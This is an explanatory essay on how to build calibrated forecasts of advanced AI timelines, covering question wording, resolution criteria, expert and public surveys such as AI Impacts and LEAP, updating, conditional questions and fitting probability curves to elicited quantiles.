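# How to produce calibrated forecasts of advanced AI, and how to combine expert and public judgement

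## What a forecast of AI timelines is and how a forecasting process is built

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI systems will reach a stated milestone, such as doing all the work of an AI researcher or outperforming people in every desk job. AI researchers, economists, experienced forecasters and bloggers publish timelines, and governments, companies and individuals use them to decide what to prepare for and how soon. No such milestone has been reached before, so even timelines from elaborate models depend on human judgement at several points. Forecasting research provides methods for collecting these judgements, rewarding accurate ones and combining them into a single probability.

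Published forecasts currently differ by more than twenty years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. AI Impacts, which has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016, got a median of 2042 for "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in its latest round, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), from its repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of happening by the stated date. The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and LEAP's assumes that most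 of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

| Forecast | When people answered | Milestone and condition | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would rather have only automated AI researchers than only the world's best human ones; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio.hu | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
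| AI Impacts survey, via Portfolio.hu | December 2024 | Every occupation becomes automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that a commercial AI system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour; assumes this happens before 2100 | 2050 |

Much of the gap arises because the forecasts use different milestones. An AI company could automate its research years before a machine outperforms the best tax lawyers and architects, and some further time might pass before most of a panel agreed that it had. The two AI Impacts rows show how much the choice of milestone can matter. Their dates are 56 years apart even though they come from a single survey, and according to the survey report, it is unclear why the difference is so large. The forecasts were also made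 at different times. The researchers who gave 2042 answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 were released.

Still, some of the difference between forecasts is plain disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, used the same milestone and new evidence as the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, finds more generally that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often come to very different conclusions about timelines.

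### Probabilities for an event that happens once

A probability for a one-off event, such as AGI arriving by 2034, expresses how strongly the forecaster believes that it will happen, because the event can't be repeated to count how often it occurs. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can count how often it rained on days given a 30% chance of rain. A bet is the usual way to make this belief concrete. Someone who puts AGI by 2034 at 50% should think 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by then, and should be as willing to sell the ticket as to buy it (leaving aside what a dollar would be worth in that world). The outcome can't prove the probability wrong unless the forecaster said 0% or 100%.

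A timeline combines many such probabilities into one curve. For each year, the curve shows the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of that year, so it can only stay level or rise. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions*, for example, defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 25% probability that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Subtracting one probability from another gives the probability of arrival in the period between, which is 25% for 2028 to 2034. The remaining 25% beyond 2045 includes the possibility that AGI never arrives, and is equal to the probability of arrival before 2028. The median of 2034 is the year by which the probability reaches 50%, not a prediction that AGI will arrive in that year.

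Surveys produce their curves in much the same way. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes the procedure for the AI Impacts data. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. An analyst fits a continuous curve through each person's three points and then combines the curves. In both steps, the analyst has to make choices that the respondents did not make.

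The condition attached to a curve matters as much as its shape. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and the date of 2050 applies only if that happens. Under that condition, the probability is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional curve crosses 50% about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. This is rough, because multiplying a group's medians is less exact than multiplying one person's answers. Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts' date roughly seven years too early.

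### Calibration and discrimination

We can learn a lot about a forecaster from a few hundred forecasts of different events, but almost nothing from one. A forecaster is calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events she gave a 70% chance do happen.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose there are 200 questions about whether some AI system will pass some test by the end of the year, and 60 of the answers turn out to be yes. Anna knows that about 30% of such questions resolve yes, so she answers 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which systems will pass. Ben gives 90% to 50 of the questions, and 45 of those events happen. He gives 10% to the other 150, and 15 of those happen. Ben is just as well calibrated as Anna, and his forecasts also show discrimination, which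 means that on average he gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

A forecaster can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Suppose Carla sorts the questions into the same two piles as Ben but says 60% for one pile and 40% for the other. She discriminates as well as he does, but her probabilities are too close to 50%. A reader who has her track record could correct this by reading her 60% as 90% and her 40% as 10%. Anna's forecasts can't be corrected this way because they give no information about individual questions.

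Both ideas depend on a set of already resolved questions. Anna could at least look up how often AI systems pass tests of that sort. Forecasters of AGI have no such frequency to look up, so they can't use even her modest strategy.

### Three groups of judges

Forecasting studies draw on three groups of people. They choose domain experts for their knowledge of AI, economics or policy, whether or not anyone has ever checked their forecasts. They choose superforecasters for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on other subjects. The third group is the public, survey respondents who are not chosen for either subject knowledge or forecasting accuracy.

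LEAP puts the same questions to superforecasters, experts and the public, so differences in wording don't affect the comparison. One question concerned the time horizon measured by METR, an independent AI safety research organisation. This is the length of software task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster expected models to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. Across LEAP's forecasts, members of the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases, according to Portfolio.hu.

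Experts also disagree among themselves. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks of AI, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish the size of that divide, but they suggest that the mix of experts in a sample could move the median. The AI Impacts sample probably contains too few company researchers, as its authors also think, because they recruit from academic publications and the companies now publish less. If so, its 2042 estimate may be later than a balanced sample would have given.

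It remains unclear whose judgement deserves more weight. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they also work among people who have staked their careers on rapid progress. Superforecasters have a track record, but little of it involves forecasting technology decades ahead.

### The parts of the process

Going from a crowd of opinions to a usable probability takes seven steps.

1. Someone writes a question, which names an event and a deadline and lays down resolution criteria, the rules that decide how the question is settled and by whom.
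2. In elicitation, people turn what they believe into numbers, for a timeline usually several points on a curve.
3. An incentive, such as prize money, trading profit or reputation, gives them a reason to think hard and to report what they really believe.
4. A score compares each forecast with the outcome and, over many questions, adds up to a track record.
5. A correction for self-trust moves each judge some way towards the others, because people tend to give their own opinion more weight than its accuracy justifies.
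6. Pooling combines the individual forecasts into one.
7. Updating revises the result when evidence comes in, or when time passes and the event hasn't happened.

Forecasters can easily forget to update their forecasts as time passes without AGI. The *Astral Codex Ten* curve gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. If 2034 ends without AGI, the forecaster has to remove the 50% that lay before that date and double the rest. His chance of AGI by 2045 falls to 25/50, or 50%, and his median moves from 2034 to 2045, even though he has changed his mind about nothing else.

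The AI Futures Project has documented unusually well how it updates its forecasts on evidence. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would keep rather than all its software engineers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

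On 5 November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at the AI company Anthropic. Benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November below 4%.

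Events with a 4% probability should happen about one time in 25, so the surprise alone doesn't show that the model was bad. It does shift weight to any rival model that gave the result a higher probability. Suppose a rival gave it 40%, ten times as much, and a forecaster had thought the rival only 10% likely to be right. The odds on the rival rise from 1:9 to 10:9, so she should now think it about 53% likely to be right. One observation can justify that large a shift only if it is sound, and here METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The methods the team then tried gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028.

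A forecaster's updating can be checked before the outcome is known. If she can foresee that next year's evidence will raise her probability, she should raise it today, so her revisions for a fixed event shouldn't move predictably in one direction. The AI Impacts medians for HLMI went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. These moves in the same direction are some evidence of slow updating, though weak, because there are only three and the respondents changed between surveys. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many reactions to METR's findings look like overdue corrections.

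### Why AI is a hard case

The steps work best on questions that resolve soon, often and without argument, and AGI questions do none of these. Sarma and colleagues, whose review was drafted mainly by large language models under the direction of human researchers, call the field's infrastructure immature. They say it lacks, among other things, resolved forecasts for checking calibration, benchmarks that models don't quickly max out, and independent tests of the influential models. No forecast of AGI has ever resolved. If a LEAP panelist made a forecast about 2050 in 2026, it couldn't be scored for 24 years, far too late to help decide how much weight to give her opinion.

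People may not even agree on whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22.3% of them said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as the ability to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, a much lower bar than LEAP's. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, but even the low end of that range, about 14%, is a sizeable minority.

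Nearer-term questions, such as those about next year's benchmarks or revenues, resolve soon enough to build a track record, but their outcomes are correlated. When AI progress is fast, benchmark scores, revenues and coding performance all exceed forecasts in the same year, and anyone who leaned towards fast progress looks accurate on every question. If the outcomes of n questions have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information on a forecaster's calibration as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are equivalent to about three independent ones, and 100 questions to only about 3.3.

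Steady trends can also hide jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models improving sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and can't yet say whether better methods will make them easier to forecast.

Forecasts of AI can also change the outcome they predict. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they urge the industry to pause. If the industry did pause, nobody could find out whether their forecast of 2027 would have been right.

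Surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one of them, but they probably give it too much weight. The AI Futures Project built its original model on METR's time horizons, *Astral Codex Ten* cites the same graph, and survey respondents read the same news as everyone else, so a flaw in one widely watched measurement could bias all the methods in the same direction.

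They advise governments to use forecasts to help construct scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want conditional questions, because an official can't tell from a bare 20% chance of some event whether a given policy would change it. This approach suits contingency plans, which are cheap to draw up. It is less helpful for deciding whether to delay a product or spend billions on safeguards, because whoever decides must weigh cost against likelihood and will use a probability, whether or not they state it.

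## Writing questions that can be settled

Two people can both give "AI will transform work by 2030" a 40% probability and mean different things. One may think chatbots in every office would count, while the other has mass unemployment in mind. In 2030 they won't agree on whether it happened, so nobody can use their answers to check their calibration. Question writers prevent this by setting resolution criteria, which specify at least a threshold, a date, a data source and a judge.

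### From a worry to a question

Suppose a US labour department official who is worried about office jobs writes the question "Will AI transform office work by 2030?" "Transform" has no defined threshold. "Office work" might or might not include lawyers. "By 2030" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. The draft also doesn't specify what data will be used to settle the question or who will decide the answer.

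Her second attempt is "Will AI eliminate 20% of office jobs by the end of 2030?" This looks precise, but she hasn't said which year's total the 20% refers to. Worse, the judge would have to work out how many jobs disappeared because of AI and how many because of a recession or outsourcing, and economists can argue about that for years. She can avoid the argument by asking about a number that a statistical agency publishes anyway:

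> Will average US employment in office and administrative support occupations in 2030 be at least 20% below its 2025 average? A named labour economist who makes no forecast on this question will judge it, using the annual averages from the Current Population Survey as the Bureau of Labor Statistics first publishes them. If the Bureau changes its occupational categories, the judge will apply the Bureau's conversion. If no comparable figure appears by 30 June 2031, the question is void.

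She can test this draft by inventing outcomes and asking several colleagues to settle the question for each one. Employment might fall by 19.6%, or the Bureau might merge two categories. Employment might also fall by 25% in a deep recession while hardly anyone uses AI. The question would still resolve yes, because it no longer mentions AI, an omission that makes it easier to settle. A companion question about how much office workers use AI would help her interpret the result.

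Survey designers can also check how people read a draft. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology says the group asked trial respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they thought each question meant. The survey still contains the best-known wording puzzle in AI forecasting.

### Every task or every occupation

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a 56-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for full automation, meaning the automation of every occupation, in AI Impacts' December 2024 round. The gap is puzzling because both questions set the same standard for the machines. In both, AI Impacts also told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

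In every survey round, researchers have predicted that full automation will arrive decades after HLMI. It should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

| Survey round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
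| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), and the last comes from Portfolio.hu. AI Impacts originally published 2059 for HLMI in 2022 and later recalculated it as 2060. The gap is much smaller at the early end of the curves. In 2023 the researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037.

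Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions that might explain the gap. First, AI Impacts told only the HLMI respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, since it would matter much only if respondents thought such disruption very likely. The second difference is a more promising explanation. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when four specific occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, would be automated, and name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about a particular job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later date for full automation.

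The 2024 preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, adds that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation", or may think about adoption despite the instruction. Respondents' own examples count somewhat against the first possibility, because the jobs they named as last to be automated were most often in computing and mathematics. Sarma and colleagues accidentally give the second some support by describing full automation as requiring economic deployment, which is the reading the question rules out.

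AI Impacts could distinguish between some of these explanations by asking a random half of respondents the full-automation question without first showing them the list of jobs. Until someone does, averaging 2042 and 2098 makes little sense. If respondents see a difference between the two milestones, the average is a forecast of neither, and if they don't, at least one of the dates is wrong by decades.

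### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts has tested another choice of wording by randomly assigning respondents to one of two forms of the same question. Half of them are given three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and say how many years it will take to reach each. The other half are given three dates, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each.

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to supply either years or probabilities when forecasting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The 50% date was 2040 among those who supplied years and 2057 among those who supplied probabilities. Because the groups were random and large, the form of the question must have caused most of the difference. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed an effect in the same direction.

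One plausible reason is that respondents infer what a normal answer looks like from the numbers in the question. A respondent who sees "40 years" may take it for an ordinary horizon and give high probabilities only to horizons about that long. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally, and the combined 50% date was 24 years away, in 2047. Equal weighting is only a convention. A survey that used a single form could have reported a date seven years earlier or ten years later, even if respondents' beliefs were the same.

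The trend between surveys is more trustworthy than the estimate from any one survey, because every survey mixes the two question forms. Even the question form that gave longer timelines produced an estimate of 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

In a small group, an interviewer can ask each forecaster for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening and for the event's probability by a fixed year, then point out any conflict. If she names 2040 as her 50% year but gives only a 30% chance by 2043, she has to change one of the answers. AI Impacts asks each respondent only one form of the question to avoid confusion, so it can't catch such conflicts.

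Wording can have much larger effects when people have little feel for the numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower when the researchers first gave examples of the odds of other rare events. Wording doesn't always matter this much. In 2023, AI Impacts put three versions of a question about human extinction or similar disempowerment to its respondents, and reported medians of 5% or 10% for each. Question writers can't tell in advance how much the wording will matter, so they have to test at least two versions.

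### When a panel is the judge

No statistical agency will publish a figure showing whether AGI exists, so the Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of LEAP's panelists settle its AGI question. Besides the cost limit, the full wording requires the system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

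The institute worded parts of this question carefully. It measures professionals by their 2025 performance, so the standard doesn't rise as AI helps people get better at their jobs, and its cost limit excludes a capable system that is too expensive to use. The phrase "every occupation" is the weak point, because one exception should be enough for a no, but few panelists will check hundreds of occupations. Most will probably rely on a general impression. They may also adopt whatever definition of AGI is common at the time. In the Cybernews poll that Playtech reported, more than a fifth of researchers already said that AGI exists, under a looser definition.

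The institute has described the milestone in two ways. A footnote to its results defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms top humans on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, but it sets no cost limit and does not require the system to cover every occupation. A reader who relied on the footnote would apply the 2050 date to a different event.

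A forecast of a panel's verdict also differs from a forecast of the event. Suppose a panelist gives AGI a 10% chance by 2035. She thinks a majority of the panel would recognise AGI with 90% probability if it existed, and would wrongly declare it with 10% probability if it didn't. Her forecast that the panel will declare AGI should then be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, almost double her probability for AGI. The two kinds of error cancel out when her probability for AGI is 50%, so the distortion is largest, in relative terms, in the early years of a timeline, when that probability is low.

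In a 2025 LEAP question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Its report then stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics objected that the panelists had forecast the share of people who would choose that scenario, not its probability.

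Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. She should therefore expect a share of 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%, or 28%. The institute scores these answers by squared error, which rewards reporting the expected share, so her best answer is 28% even though her probability is 20%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 15%. Few people work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster said afterwards that he had misread the question. The 23% can't be converted back into a probability because nobody knows how many panelists gave their own probability instead of the share they expected.

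The critics also thought the scenarios could influence panelists' answers. Even the slow scenario included robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, so a panelist who expected much less progress still had to choose "slow" as the nearest match. These options might make rapid progress look like a moderate guess, but testing this would require comparing answers to differently worded scenarios.

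The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. Members of the team defended the question's design. They wanted a question they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was. They also argued that asking about the panel gives even a stubborn panelist, who would call any outcome rapid, a reason to predict her colleagues' answers honestly. This was one of 18 questions, and the report's main findings rest on several.

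These are good reasons to ask what the panel will say, but they don't explain why the institute left out the direct question. The critics suggested also asking panelists for their own probability. That would have taken one more line, and most readers wanted that number, even though nobody could score it.

### Why benchmark questions go wrong

Leading benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a score, often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note. Models then score so close to the maximum that further progress no longer shows. So although a question about the top score at the end of 2028 seems to need no panel, its answer may be nearly certain in 2027.

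Something similar nearly happened to LEAP in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI models would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model, which already exceeded the public's median.

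Benchmarks also contain mistakes. The research group Epoch AI has issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI found faulty tasks when it audited SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software. If 10% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores only 90%, and a question about reaching 95% can't resolve yes. Once the publisher corrects the keys, the same model scores 100%. The criteria therefore have to name a version of the benchmark and state what happens if the publisher corrects it.

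Test problems can also leak into models' training data, so that a high score partly reflects memorization. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping problems secret or replacing them every month. Secrecy suits a forecasting question better, because new problems may be easier or harder, so a threshold of 80% may not mean the same thing two years later.

Scores also depend on the test set-up. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 30% of attempts. If the testers allow five independent attempts and count any success, it scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The required success rate also matters. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025, METR estimated that one model could complete tasks of nearly five hours with 50% success. Four months later, the record at 80% success was still 1.5 hours. So the question "When will AI complete four-hour tasks?" had already been settled for a 50% success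 rate but was still open for 80%. A usable question specifies the success rate, the number of attempts, the tools, the computing budget and who runs the test.

### Questions about impact

Even a sound benchmark measures only what a model can do in a test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that large benchmark gains may or may not lead to effects on society. Astral Codex Ten forecasts the delay separately. It gives a 25% chance that going from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them takes less than three years, and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Its median date for the capability is 2034, so on this forecast the effect on work could easily come in the 2040s.

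Revenue is the quickest of the usual impact measures to respond, and companies have their own reasons to track it. But news reports often give annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If a company's monthly revenue doubles over a year and reaches $4 billion in December, its annualised revenue is $48 billion, though it took in only about $36 billion that year. A question that doesn't define "revenue" could therefore resolve either way.

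Hours worked with AI are a closer measure of what worries the official. On a LEAP question about the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, experts answered 18% and the public 10%, according to Portfolio.hu. But "assist" is ambiguous, because a worker who asks a chatbot one question in an hour might count the whole hour or none of it.

Employment is what the official actually cares about, and governments have measured it for decades. It is also the slowest to react, since a company can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone, and a recession can swamp whatever AI does. She would do best to ask about all three. If revenue and assisted hours soar while employment holds steady, she has learned that adoption hasn't yet cost many office jobs, which neither a benchmark nor the employment figure could have told her alone. (Which short-run questions say most about the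 distant ones is a separate problem.)

### If X, how likely is Y?

A conditional question asks how probable one event is if another happens. The judge scores the forecast if the condition is met and voids it otherwise. Forecasters need such questions when a forecast depends on an assumption that may fail, as with the HLMI respondents, who had to assume that science continues undisrupted. They also help an official who wants to know what the world will probably look like if a law passes, although she can't infer the law's effect from the answer.

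Suppose a country may pass a law requiring a licence to train large AI models, and forecasters estimate the chance of a serious AI accident. Progress will be either fast or slow.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of an accident with the law | 30% | 4% |
| Chance of an accident without the law | 40% | 5% |

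The law reduces the risk in both cases. Passing it for certain would give a 17% risk of an accident, and blocking it for certain would give 22.5%. Yet the probability of an accident if the law passes is (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.35, or about 26%, and the same calculation gives about 16% if it fails. The first forecast is higher because legislators are much more likely to act when progress is fast, so the law's passage is itself a sign of danger. An official who compared these two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the law causes accidents, even though both are well calibrated.

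She can get closer to the law's effect by adding the common cause to the condition, for example by asking separately about the cases where METR's time horizon is above and below some length when legislators vote. But each extra condition makes the judge more likely to void the question, and she can never be sure she has thought of every common cause. A lottery would remove the problem. If the government drew lots to decide which companies needed a licence first, the order would be unrelated to how dangerous each company's models were, so the difference between the two conditional forecasts would be the effect that forecasters expect the licence to have on a company.

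## Asking experts for their judgement

The choice of people to answer a question can matter as much as its wording. The two best-known projects that ask AI experts for forecasts take almost opposite approaches. AI Impacts writes to thousands of researchers in each round and asks for about 15 minutes of their time. The Forecasting Research Institute picked a few hundred prominent people for LEAP and sends them a new survey every month.

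### A census and a panel

For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. According to Portfolio.hu, 2,052 people (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts tries to keep opinions from affecting who replies. In 2023 it told invitees only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents $50 each.

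For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading companies and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and a sample of the public also take part. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and, in all, wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. AI Impacts asks only a random subset of its respondents for written comments, so LEAP is better for finding out why people expect what they do.

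The AI Impacts survey has the better claim to represent a population, since AI Impacts tries to reach everyone who published at those outlets. Its weakness is that 90% of the people invited didn't reply. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Those respondents make up about 5% of the people invited, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed with them, to 95%, if all of them agreed. More respondents wouldn't narrow that range much unless the response rate also rose. AI Impacts mentions another survey of AI researchers that was 53% larger than its own 2023 round but had a response rate of 4%.

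Neither extreme is likely, so we need to estimate how much the researchers who didn't reply could plausibly differ from those who did. AI Impacts checked this in several ways for its 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%, so it is hard to attribute that figure to worried people being more likely to take part. Women replied at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI earlier, so a complete sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite concern to over-representing worried people, that surveys may over-represent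 researchers who are optimistic about their field.

All these checks rely on traits that AI Impacts could look up or on the answers of people who did reply, so none of them measures the views of people who didn't. As a more direct test, AI Impacts suggests paying some invitees much more than $50. If the extra money brought in many more people and their answers were similar to everyone else's, non-response would be a much smaller concern.

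LEAP's selection is harder to assess because the institute chose the panelists itself. People who agree to fill in a long survey every month may also differ from equally prominent colleagues who refuse, and the busiest company researchers are probably the most likely to refuse. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, so a somewhat different mix of professions would hardly have changed the medians. The results might still depend on which people within each profession agreed to take part.

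### Who changed their mind

The 50% date for HLMI in the AI Impacts survey moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, the largest shift in the series. Some of that shift could come from a change in who was surveyed rather than from researchers changing their minds, because AI Impacts draws a new sample each time and went from two outlets to six in 2023. Comparing the 2022 answers with those of 2023 respondents from the original two outlets would separate the two explanations.

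A change in who is surveyed can also hide a change in experts' opinions. Suppose company researchers give HLMI by 2040 a 60% chance and academics give it 40%. If company researchers' share of the sample falls from 30% to 10% because they publish less, the average drops from 46% to 42% even though no one has changed their estimate. A real shift towards earlier dates would raise the average only if it more than offset that drop.

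LEAP avoids this problem, at least on the questions it repeats, by asking the same people again. It also needs fewer people to measure a change with the same precision. Let σ be the standard deviation of experts' probabilities and r the correlation between one person's answers in two rounds. The variance of the measured change in the average is 2σ²/n with n new people in each round, and 2σ²(1 − r)/n with the same n people in both. If r is 0.8, 340 panelists measure a change as precisely as 1,700 new people in each round.

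But a panel can become less representative over time. People drop out, and if the sceptics leave first, the panel will seem to have become more bullish. Those who stay get a lot of practice at forecasting, which improves their accuracy but makes them less typical of experts. The institute can limit the first problem by calculating each change only from people who answered both times, but the second may be unavoidable.

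### From three numbers to a timeline

Nobody can state a whole probability curve, so interviewers ask for a few quantiles. The 25% quantile of a milestone's arrival date is the year by which the forecaster thinks it has a 25% chance of having arrived. LEAP asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of many quantities. For the share of US working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median answers were 9% for the 25% quantile and 18% for the 50% quantile, so the typical expert saw a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%.

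An interviewer can get these numbers by repeatedly splitting the possible outcomes into equally likely halves. She first asks for a year such that arrival before it and arrival after it (or never) seem equally likely. Then she asks for a year that splits the earlier half equally, and another for the later half. She can check an answer with an urn that holds one red ball and three white ones. A forecaster who says 25% by 2031 should have no preference between winning a prize if the milestone arrives by 2031 and winning it if he draws the red ball. If he prefers the urn, 25% is higher than he really believes.

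Suppose that at the end of 2026 he settles on 25% by the end of 2031, 50% by the end of 2038 and 75% by the end of 2050. Those dates are 5, 12 and 24 years away. A simple curve that fits them is the exponential, in which the chance that the milestone has still not arrived halves every 12 years:

P(arrival within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/12)

AI Impacts fits gamma curves, a family that includes the exponential, to its respondents' answers, according to a passage from its 2023 paper quoted in thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*. An analyst could just as reasonably use a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The best lognormal fit to the same answers has a median of 11.3 years and a standard deviation of 1.16 in natural logarithms.

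| Arrival by the end of | Forecaster's answer | Exponential | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | not asked | 6% | 2% |
| 2031 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| 2038 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 2050 | 75% | 75% | 74% |
| 2076 | not asked | 94% | 90% |

Both curves fit the forecaster's answers to within about two percentage points, but one gives three times the other's probability of arrival in the next year. That probability comes from the analyst's choice of curve rather than from the forecaster, so it is better to ask the forecaster for it directly.

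Under both curves, the milestone is certain to arrive eventually. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that it never will, the analyst should divide the forecaster's three probabilities by 0.9, fit the curve to the resulting 28%, 56% and 83%, and then multiply the whole curve by 0.9.

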